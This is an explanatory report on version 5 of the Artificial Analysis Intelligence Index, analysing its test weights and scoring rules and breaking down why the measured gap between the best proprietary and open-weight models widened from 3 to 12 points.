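# The gap between proprietary and open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5

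## What the Intelligence Index measures and what version 5 changed

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores language models out of 100 based on their results on a set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company in San Francisco, runs the tests itself and publishes the scores for free. On October 27, 2026, it released version 5, which replaced much of the set. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best proprietary model leads the best open-weight model by 12 points. Under the previous version, v4.3, the lead was 3 points. Some readers concluded that the old tests had overstated the ability of open-weight models, and others that the new index understates it.

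An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. A proprietary model is available only through the service of its developer or a licensed provider. The open-weight gap is the index score of the best proprietary model minus that of the best open-weight model. Artificial Analysis also counts a model as open-weight if its developer has promised to release the weights later. The open-weight model behind the 12-point figure is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot had announced but not released when version 5 came out.

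### The company

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant, needed to know which model was good enough for each step, and found that almost nobody was testing models independently. The site went live in January 2024. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, the founders said the company had just over 20 people. Businesses subscribe to its reports, and companies that build AI pay it to benchmark their products privately. Nobody pays to appear on the public site. An Artificial Analysis sales page lists subscriptions starting at $3,000 a quarter and includes leading AI labs among the subscribers.

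Artificial Analysis sells to some of the firms it ranks, which is common among rating businesses. Its main safeguard against manipulation is what Hill-Smith calls a mystery shopper policy, in which staff open accounts that nobody can trace to the company and rerun the tests there. This could expose a lab that supplied a specially tuned model for testing and a different one to the public.

Artificial Analysis lists eight backers on its website. They include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Shawn Wang, who conducted the Latent Space interview. Two others are Clem Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, and Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board. Andrew Ng is also a backer, and DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded, disclosed his stake when it covered version 4 of the index in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence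 Index*. These backers have interests on both sides of the open-weight question, so they seem unlikely to push the index in one direction.

The same article called the index "an important measuring stick", and the company lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the *Financial Times* and the US Federal Reserve among those who have cited it publicly. Much of its appeal is that a single number lets people compare a new model with its rivals. When the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B appeared in August 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison opened his note on it with its index score of 52, the same as that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Luna.

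A model's score applies only to the version of the index that produced it. In September, after two updates to the tests, Artificial Analysis gave Luna a score of 38 for the same model at the same effort setting (a control for how much a model reasons before it answers, from low to max). The ranking can change too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was one point ahead of Luna in August and two points behind in September.

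### The formula

The index is a weighted average. On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis sorts nine tests into four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General) and gives each category a quarter of the total. With every test result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the calculation is:

Index = 15 × AA-Briefcase + 5 × AutomationBench-AA + 5 × GDP.pdf + 15 × FrontierCode + 10 × Terminal-Bench + 15 × Terminal-Bench-Science + 10 × CritPt + 10 × AA-Omniscience accuracy + 5 × (1 − AA-Omniscience hallucination rate) + 10 × HLE-Diamond

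A lead of 10 percentage points on one of the most heavily weighted tests therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, and the same lead on GDP.pdf adds 0.5 points.

| Test | Category | Weight | Size | Scoring rule | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge Work | 15% | 91 tasks in 4 scenarios | Elo rating from rubric checks and pairwise comparisons, rescaled | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge Work | 5% | 657 tasks | Share of objectives completed; zero for breaking a guardrail | Yes |
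| GDP.pdf | Knowledge Work | 5% | 100 tasks | Share of attempts that meet every criterion | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 132 tasks | Tests and a weighted rubric; zero for failing any blocking check | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 66 tasks | Pass only if every check passes | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 15% | 70 tasks | Pass only if every check passes | No |
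| CritPt v2 hard subset | Science | 10% | 40 problems | Share of correct answers | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 15% | 3,000 questions | Accuracy (10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%) | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 1,000 questions | Share of correct answers | No |

A private test's questions or answers are hidden from the public so that developers cannot train on them. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It does much less against training toward a test, where a developer chooses training data and tasks that resemble a known test without copying its questions. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that training toward tests was the biggest problem on his list, though he was careful not to call it cheating. Once everybody watches a test, labs get better at it, but the gains may not carry over to anything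 else.

The "Yes" entries also cover quite different arrangements. Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private. Zapier publishes AutomationBench but holds back the 657 tasks used for scoring. Artificial Analysis has put sample questions online for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. For CritPt, the solutions and the list of the 40 problems in the subset are private. Most of the private tests therefore have some public material that a developer could practice on.

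AA-Briefcase needs a conversion, because its result is not a percentage. It is an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. The players here are models. A game is a comparison of two submissions for the same task, in which a language model picks the one with the better analysis or the better presentation. AA-Briefcase also has plain pass-or-fail checks, and Artificial Analysis turns the results of those into artificial head-to-head matches so that they can enter the same rating. It pins GPT-5.5 at medium effort to a rating of 1000 and then computes

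(Elo − 500) / 2000

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. A rating of 500 earns nothing, 1000 earns a quarter of the available 15 points, and 2500 would earn them all. Every 100 points of Elo move the index by 0.75. The October leader on this test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1812, would collect about 9.8 points. The company freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model. As Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns in the notes to his gallery of model designs, the Elo on the website can later drift away from the one inside the total.

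Several of the other scoring rules are strict. A task on either terminal test counts only if every check passes, and GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA give partial credit, but one serious mistake cancels it. These five tests make up half of the index. A model that gets most of each task right can score about as badly on them as one that gets nothing right, and two models of fairly similar skill can get very different scores.

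Language models, all of them proprietary, do at least part of the grading on five tests. OpenAI's Luna models grade GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and the FrontierCode rubric. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce any bias toward submissions from a judge's own model family. A judge's preferences could matter most on AA-Briefcase. They have little influence on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, where the grader only has to compare an answer with a known correct one.

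In January Hill-Smith said that the company repeats its tests until it can estimate the index to within plus or minus one point, with 95% confidence. He was talking about an older version, but if version 5 is similarly precise, random variation between runs doesn't explain a gap of 3 or 12 points. The margin covers only that variation, not the choice of tests, which can change a model's score by much more than one point, as Luna's 14-point drop shows.

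### The tests

FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as version 5 of the index. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with people who maintain open-source software. Each of the 132 tasks asks an agent to make a change to a real repository, and the grading is meant to determine whether a maintainer would accept that change into the project. Hidden tests check that the code works, and a rubric covers what the tests miss. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous edition, mentions clean style and respect for the project's conventions. Some criteria are blocking, and an attempt scores zero if it fails any of these or if the agent looks up the solution.

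Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presented the first edition, reports that more than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new edition's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The grading standards are also higher.

Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands in a terminal. Researchers at Stanford developed it with the team behind Terminal-Bench and scientists from other institutions, who took the tasks from real scientific practice. Of the tasks, 19 come from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the earth sciences. Each model attempts every task three times, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt.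 Because the benchmark has so few tasks and so much weight in the index, solving a single task on all three attempts adds about 0.2 index points.

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis used to run only the old exam's 2,158 text questions, but HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with an image. Models that cannot take images, including some open-weight models, receive only the text of those questions, which still count toward their scores. Because HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, this could lower such a model's index score by at most 2.7 points, and by less if it guesses some of the answers correctly.

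CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Version 2 of the set corrected errors and unclear statements. For the index, Artificial Analysis then dropped the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five of their attempts, and kept the other 40. The cut lowers the score of any model that could solve the easy problems. It widens the gap between one of those seven models and a weaker one only if the weaker model trails by more on the 40 hard problems than on the 30 easy ones, which seems likely but is not guaranteed. Models can also now write and run Python code, whereas before they had to answer without tools.

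CritPt, FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase run in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. The two terminal tests run every model in mini-swe-agent instead.

AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics and rewards a model for admitting that it does not know. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not get right. The DeepLearning.AI article defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but it also gave one model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating and none of the 10 for accuracy. The version 1.1 update removed old public questions and ones that had become too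 easy, but scores on the test's own scale fell by only 2 points on average.

The other four tests were in the index before version 5. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files, and models must produce finished documents such as spreadsheets and memos. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out routine office tasks across simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and similar products. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, consists of questions about long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the general counterpart of the science test, with tasks from software engineering, system administration and security.

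### From version 4.1 to version 5

Most of these changes came in stages. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) presented v4.1 as a shift toward agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Only two of v4.1's nine tests were private, AA-Omniscience (12% of the weight) and CritPt (6%).

Version 4.2, released on September 4, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and raised the weights of AA-Omniscience and CritPt. The private share rose to 40%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called double the v4.1 figure, though by the published weights it was slightly more than double. The company said it wanted to make the index harder for labs to game, as well as more realistic and difficult. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models scored so near the top that the test no longer distinguished between them. The company said it had held back updates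 to keep the index stable through a run of major launches, but then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5.

Version 4.3 followed the same month. AutomationBench-AA replaced a customer-service test, which brought the private share to 45%, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced an easier edition. The reasons were much the same, and Artificial Analysis said it was bringing forward changes it had planned for version 5.

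Version 5 then raised the private share to 60%, a majority for the first time. The entire increase came from FrontierCode, which makes up 15% of the index. The other new benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, is public.

To make room, Artificial Analysis removed three public tests. GDPval-AA v2.1, which had models produce work documents from 44 occupations, had the largest weight in v4.1, at 20%, but was down to 10% by September. SciCode, also at 10%, tested writing Python code to solve scientific problems, and AA-LCR v1.1, at 5%, tested reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis also halved the weight of GDP.pdf. It has made small corrections since then. It regraded CritPt in v5.0.1 in November, and its web page *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* already lists a v5.0.2. The company now has a separate measure, the Progress Index, for comparisons across dates.

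By weight, 30% of version 5 is new, 35% consists of revised editions of tests that were in v4.3, and 35% carried over unchanged. Each release from v4.1 on made the index both more private and harder, and version 5 also shifted the weights between subjects, so it is impossible to tell from the rise from 3 points to 12 alone which of these changes caused it.

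## Where the 12 points come from and which models fell

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first in the version 5 results with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Open-weight scores drop sharply after Kimi. The best models whose weights people could already download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3, both Chinese, which scored 32 each. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 36. By this measure, no model that people could run on their own machines that day was as good as Haiku.

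### Two ways to count the gap

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, four days before version 5 of the index. The model has about 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. At first it was available only through Moonshot's apps and paid API. Moonshot promised the weights for November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but its launch post on the Kimi site already called the model open-weight.

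Artificial Analysis classed Kimi K3.1 Pro as proprietary on the model's page in October, but counted it as open-weight in the version 5 announcement.

The 3-point gap under v4.3 depends on counting Kimi as an open-weight model. Opus scored 58 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and Kimi scored 55. Without Kimi, the gap was already 12 points. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the news site The Decoder, which wrote when Kimi launched that releasing the model's weights would shrink the gap "from 12 to just 3 points".

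The Decoder's figure of 12 points is right only if a model with released weights scored 46 on v4.3. That model was probably Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, both Chinese models that Franzen lists among those Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken. It wasn't Kimi K3, which scored 44 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

The number 12 therefore appears twice, with different meanings:

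| Open-weight models counted | Gap under v4.3 | Gap under v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released and announced weights | 3 (58 against 55) | 12 (58 against 46) |
| Released weights only, as of October 27 | 12 (58 against 46) | 26 (58 against 32) |

The gap between proprietary and open-weight models grew with version 5, by 9 points if Kimi is counted both before and after the change and by 14 if it is left out both times. Pearl described the result as a return to normal "in spirit" for open-weight models, and the headline gap did go from 12 points to 3 and back to 12 within a week. But the earlier 12 leaves Kimi out and the later one includes it, so the matching figures don't show a return to normal.

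The better count depends on what the reader wants to know. Somebody choosing a model to download on October 27 faced a gap of 26 points. But a measure of how close the labs that publish weights had come to Anthropic and OpenAI should include Kimi, since Moonshot had already built it and its promised release was only eight days away. The 3-point gap is a weak baseline either way, because it had existed for only four days and came from a single model.

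### The gap test by test

The table splits the 12 points by test. Each entry is Opus's result minus Kimi's, multiplied by the test's weight, so a plus sign means Opus is ahead.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | +3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | +3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | +3.08 |
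| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | +1.60 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 70% | 73% | −0.15 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 26% | 31% | −0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience together | 40% | | | about +0.9 |
| Total | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

Most of these results come from the version 5 announcement. Kimi's FrontierCode result comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Franzen reported the AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf results just before version 5 came out, and both tests carried over unchanged. The figure for the last three tests is the 12 points minus the other six tests' contributions. It is approximate because Artificial Analysis rounds index scores to whole numbers, so the true gap could be from 11 to 13 points. With the rounding of the individual tests included, the remainder could be from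 about −0.7 to 2.4.

The first four tests make up half of the index by weight and account for about 11.5 of the 12 points. The two models are nearly level on the other half. Kimi is slightly ahead of Opus on AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, and is within 5 percentage points of the best model on both. It has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, so that test cannot add to Opus's lead. If the remainder of 0.9 points is about right, Opus must gain at least that much on AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience combined. Those two tests carry 30% of the weight, so its average lead on them would have to be at least about 3 percentage points.

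Kimi beats every other model on the general terminal test but gets only half as many tasks right on the scientific one. Both tests use the same harness and scoring rule, so those probably don't explain the difference. Kimi seems to be much weaker at the scientific work itself.

Moonshot had published almost the same difference at Kimi's launch. Its own comparison, which Franzen reproduces, gave Kimi 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 63.3% and Astra 68.1%. Artificial Analysis's figures are 4 to 5 points lower for all three, but the gap between Kimi and Opus is 25 points in both. Franzen cautions that Moonshot combined its own tests with scores from elsewhere, run with different agent software. This makes the close agreement more reassuring, because the gap seems to hold across different setups. The two sets of results agree less well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot put Opus ahead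 of Kimi by 66.4% to 65.7%, but at a weight of 10% that difference is worth less than a tenth of an index point.

FrontierCode adds about 3 points to Kimi's deficit against Opus, but it doesn't generally separate open-weight models from proprietary ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% on it, practically the same as Kimi, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 25.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat all three with 28%, although its overall score is 18 points below Argon's. The models well ahead of DeepSeek are all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Opus scored 46%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%. FrontierCode therefore adds so much to the open-weight gap mainly because the top proprietary model on the index happens to be from Anthropic, and it would have added almost nothing if Argon had been the leader.

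The comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which leads Kimi by 11 points overall, is much like the one with Opus. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 4.4 points of Astra's lead, HLE-Diamond and CritPt for 2.7 each, and FrontierCode for 2.5. These add up to about 12.2 points, more than the whole gap, so Kimi would be about a point ahead on the other five tests combined. The sum is slightly uncertain because Astra's CritPt result is from its high effort setting, while its overall score is from max. But it is consistent with Moonshot's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi leads Astra by 7.5 percentage points, which would be worth 0.75 index points.

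### How 3 points became 12

The previous table explains the size of the gap under version 5. Explaining why the gap grew by 9 points requires applying the same method to v4.3 as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the v4.3 weights, and Franzen gives the two models' results on the old editions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. The next table shows how many points each change in the tests added to or subtracted from each model's score. The decimals are there so that the columns add up, but the figures are not that precise.

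| Change from v4.3 to v5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of Terminal-Bench-Science | +8.85 | +5.10 | +3.75 |
| Addition of FrontierCode | +6.90 | +3.83 | +3.07 |
| Switch from Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond | +0.70 | −1.50 | +2.20 |
| Switch from CritPt to the hard subset of its second version | +2.90 | +2.00 | +0.90 |
| Halving of GDP.pdf's weight | −1.30 | −1.55 | +0.25 |
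| Everything else | −18.05 | −16.88 | −1.17 |
| Total | 0 | −9 | +9 |

"Everything else" is again a remainder, mostly the points that the models lost when Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, plus any effect of revising AA-Omniscience. Rounding could move each model's figure by a point or so.

The two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for 6.8 of the 9 points. Together they have a weight of 30%, and Opus earns 15.8 of those 30 points while Kimi earns 8.9. They replaced three tests on which Kimi had done nearly as well as Opus. Those three had a combined weight of 25%, and by this estimate Opus earned about 18 of those 25 points and Kimi about 17. On GDPval-AA, for example, Franzen gives Opus an Elo rating of 1866 and Kimi 1846, which is close to a tie.

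This also explains how Opus could score exactly 58 on both versions even though the tests did not stay equally hard for it. It lost about 18 points when the old tests were removed and gained nearly 16 from the new ones. CritPt made up most of the remaining difference, as Opus's result there rose from 32% to 61%.

Kimi's CritPt score also rose, from 25% to 45%, even though the new version keeps only the hardest problems. Models can now run Python code, which probably more than made up for the harder selection. Kimi solved 78% as many problems as Opus before the change and 74% as many after, so the gap on CritPt widened mostly because both scores rose.

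The HLE-Diamond results are harder to explain. Opus rose from 61% on the old version to 68% on the new one, while Kimi fell from 52% to 37%. This is the only test with results for both versions where the two models moved in opposite directions. Both sets of questions come from the same exam, so a change of subject can't easily explain why the gap widened from 9 to 31 percentage points.

Image questions may partly explain Kimi's drop. HLE-Diamond has 272 of them among its 1,000 questions, and the old test had none. Kimi accepts images, so it should have received them. But a model that still answered 52% of the text questions correctly and got every image question wrong would score 38%, almost exactly Kimi's result. This could be a coincidence, because the cleaning also changed which text questions are in the set and how hard they are. Checking would require separate scores for the text and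 image questions.

The gap was so small under v4.3 partly because Kimi suddenly improved at terminal work. According to Franzen, Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. The benchmark had a 10% weight, so this improvement accounted for 5.4 of the 11 points that K3.1 Pro gained over K3 on v4.3. Most of the other gains were smaller. AutomationBench-AA rose from 58% to 73%, which added 0.75 points, and Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 52%, which added 0.5. CritPt and SciCode each rose by 2 percentage points, together adding 0.4 index points.

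So Kimi had come close to the top largely by improving a lot on one test, with only modest progress in physics and scientific coding. Version 5 kept that test at the same weight, and Kimi still gets 6.7 of its 46 points from it. But Version 5 also added a science test with a higher weight, where Kimi is far from the top.

### Which models fell

The models at the top of the old ranking fared very differently:

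| Model | Status on October 27 | v4.3 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 55 or less | 57 | At least +2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Announced weights | 55 | 46 | −9 (−16%) |
| Best model with released weights | Released weights | 46 | 32 | −14 (−30%) |

Astra's v4.3 figure is an upper limit. Franzen lists Astra among the models that Kimi had overtaken, so Astra can't have scored higher than Kimi's 55.

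The 14-point fall in the last row may compare two different models, since the best released model under v4.3 is not necessarily the best under v5. But if no released model scored above 46 under v4.3, neither DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nor GLM-5.3 can have lost more than 14 points.

The difference between announced and released weights is as important as the difference between open-weight and proprietary models. From v4.3 to v5, Kimi's score fell from 95% of Opus's to 79%, while the best score among models with released weights fell from 79% of Opus's to 55%. Relative to Opus, Kimi in v5 is where the best released model was in v4.3.

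Terminal-Bench-Science is again a large part of the reason. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best released model on that test, scored 13% to Opus's 59%. That difference accounts for 6.9 index points, more than a quarter of DeepSeek's 26-point deficit. Artificial Analysis found that most of the open-weight models it tested scored under 10%, which puts each of those models more than 7 index points behind Opus on this test alone. Even Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20%. FrontierCode accounts for much less of DeepSeek's deficit against Opus, at 2.7 points.

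Kimi's ranking fell along with its score, from fourth place to ninth by Pearl's count. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis added the day before Pearl's article appeared, probably passed it, but that explains at most one of the five lost places.

Among the leading models, the Chinese ones fell the most. Kimi lost 9 points, while Opus held steady and Astra rose. But we can't tell from these figures whether being Chinese had anything to do with the fall, because the three best open-weight models in the version 5 launch results were all Chinese. No open-weight model from outside China scored above 32, and a stronger one would help separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight. If any proprietary models fell from the middle of the old ranking, that would also weaken the case that openness explains the fall.

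### Changes since the launch

Opus held first place for one day. On October 28, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 59, which widened the open-weight gap to 13 points. Google cited the score in the second sentence of its announcement. At the time, Google had not yet released Carbon, and the public could not download the open-weight model used to measure the gap.

A larger change came in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. This puts the leader 19 points ahead of Kimi's 46. Fable's score is from version 5.0.1, after the CritPt regrade, while Kimi's is from the original version 5. This difference should matter little, because CritPt has a weight of 10%, so the regrade would have to move Kimi's CritPt result by 10 percentage points to change its index score by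 1.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still used the older figure on December 4, putting Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. That matches the October gap to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but leaves out Fable 5.2.

EconoTimes also describes Kimi as an open-weight system and doesn't mention pending weights. If Kimi counts as released, the gap is now 19 points under both ways of counting, but the trend since October differs. The gap grew from 12 points if Kimi is included from the start, but shrank from 26 if Kimi is excluded until its weights were released, because the best downloadable model then improved by 14 points and the leader by only 7.

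## Did the old index flatter open-weight models, or does the new one penalize them?

Before October, people who believed that open-weight models had nearly caught up could cite the Intelligence Index. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, cited it in September under the heading "Open models caught up on capability and price." *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. On version 4.1.1 of the index, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

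In October, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points to 12 because the tests changed. Mozilla warned that the gap resets with every release cycle, but no new release explains this change. Either the old tests made open-weight models look better than they are, or the new ones make them look worse, or both.

### The case against the old tests

Since September, one of Artificial Analysis's stated aims has been to make the index harder to game. With version 5, it cited contamination as the reason for keeping FrontierCode's tasks private. It reports that open-weight models "fall further behind in v5" and names the tests where they trail most, but it doesn't attribute the wider gap to leaked tests or any other cause.

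Pearl took the hidden questions as a sign that Artificial Analysis wanted to curb "benchmaxxing", which he describes as preparing models for a test by feeding them old questions found online. Business Insider collected more reactions in early November, and VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) relayed them in Vietnamese. In one, Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the cloud computing company Snowflake, wrote on X that the gap had grown from 3 points to 12 with private tests, and asked whether open models were really catching up or whether the earlier tests had leaked. He also argued that AI companies that know exactly how a model will be tested can train it to excel at those tasks, and that it may not do as well in real use.

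Ramaswamy alleges both contamination and training toward the tests, and hiding the questions addresses contamination much better than it addresses training toward the tests. If training toward the tests is the main problem, version 5 may develop it too once labs have had a few months to work on the new set.

His summary also oversimplifies the change. Nearly half of version 4.3 was already private, and the two tests with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are public.

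A longer comparison helps his side more. Mozilla's three-point gap dates from September 1, when less than a fifth of the index was private. By late October, just before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, the private share was 45% and the gap was 12 points. One would expect this if the public tests had favored open-weight models. But the leading models also changed during those weeks and the tests became harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of making tests private.

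Snowflake offers its customers both proprietary and open-weight models, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in which models are good value. That interest doesn't obviously bias him toward either answer.

Nathan Lambert thinks the old ranking rated open-weight models too highly, VnExpress reports. He co-founded Trillium Labs, a company that researches language models. He also builds open models and helped create OLMo, a family of models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture he gave at Harvard five days before version 5 came out, he argued that AI needs more openness for safety and long-term innovation. People who want open models to succeed have little reason to talk down their scores, so his opinion deserves more weight than the same remark from a proprietary lab.

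Lambert's view deserves somewhat less weight than that suggests, because the new index confirmed a suspicion he had held since long before version 5. In February, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) noted that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk of open models being closer to the frontier than ever.

A wide gap also does only limited harm to his cause, because he can use it to argue for more funding for open models. In the Harvard lecture, he warned that the US is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem because its AI is so closed, and he called for continued investment in openness.

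Business Insider's article also cited evidence from outside the tests. Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many providers. He estimated that a single rack of high-end Nvidia servers, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on October 27, which is surprisingly little traffic for a company that gets so much attention.

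But low traffic is weak evidence of low ability, because customers also choose models by habit, reliability and where their data goes. Some experts cautioned that OpenRouter covers only part of the market. This matters especially for open-weight models, because OpenRouter's figures don't count use on people's own machines.

Some of the interest in the result is financial. According to VnExpress, American experts had worried that cheap, downloadable Chinese models would make it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices, but judging by the new ranking, they may have overestimated the danger. The companies at the top of the new ranking therefore have the most to gain from the view that the old tests made open-weight models look too good.

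The old index flattered open-weight models in particular only if their developers benefited from leaks or trained toward the tests more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did. If every lab did so equally, all the scores would be too high, but the gap might be about right. Open-weight labs plausibly did so more, because they are smaller and less well known in the West, and a high rank is very good advertising for them. But proprietary labs also care about the ranking, and Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon announcement with it. Neither Ramaswamy's question nor Lambert's judgment establishes that the two groups differed.

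### The case against the new tests

The claim that version 5 penalizes open-weight models could mean that Artificial Analysis scores them by a different rule, chose tests on which they happen to be weak, or relies on tests that outsiders can't check.

There is little evidence that the index scores open-weight models by a different rule. The formula has no term for openness, and every model takes the same tests, weighted the same way. Artificial Analysis treats openness specially only in counting a model as open once the release of its weights is announced, which makes the gap look smaller. The image questions in HLE-Diamond lower the scores of models without vision, but they would affect a proprietary model without vision just as much, and they don't affect Kimi.

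The individual results don't look like a blanket bias against open-weight models either. Kimi is in first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode, which probably wouldn't happen if the index were built to penalize open-weight models.

The complaint about the choice of tests is much stronger. Stephen Hsu, a physicist whom Pearl quotes, believes that American models outmatch Chinese ones in math and science. He wrote that he had recently talked to many Chinese labs and that "they have not prioritized this area at all". If he is right, the gap could have widened without leaked questions, because the Chinese labs worked on other things and Artificial Analysis then added a large science test.

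Hsu's explanation accounts for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The two science tests make up a little under half of the 12 points between Opus and Kimi, and HLE-Diamond, which includes science questions, may add to that. But Kimi also trails on FrontierCode, which tests software engineering. Hsu didn't name the labs he talked to, and Moonshot, at least, was already measuring its model's scientific work, since it published a Terminal-Bench-Science result at launch.

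The weights also changed in a way that hurt Kimi. Tests of office work fell from 40% of the index in version 4.3 to 25% in version 5, because Artificial Analysis gave less weight to two tests on which Kimi had kept up with Opus.

The company says the index measures capabilities "across tasks reflecting real-world usage today", but a quarter of it now consists of scientific research tasks and research-level physics problems. Most businesses choosing a model will never ask it to do either. A company that wants a model for spreadsheets and reports could reasonably argue that version 4.3 was closer to its needs, and that the 12 points exaggerate how much worse Kimi would be for it.

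The index also tests factual knowledge, which makes up about 15% of the total, split between AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. These questions are hard even for the leading models. On HLE-Diamond, Opus scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%.

Larger models generally remember more facts, so such tests tend to favor models that are too big for most people to run. This puts small open-weight models at a disadvantage, even if their users would let them search the web. But size does little to explain a poor result from a model as large as Kimi.

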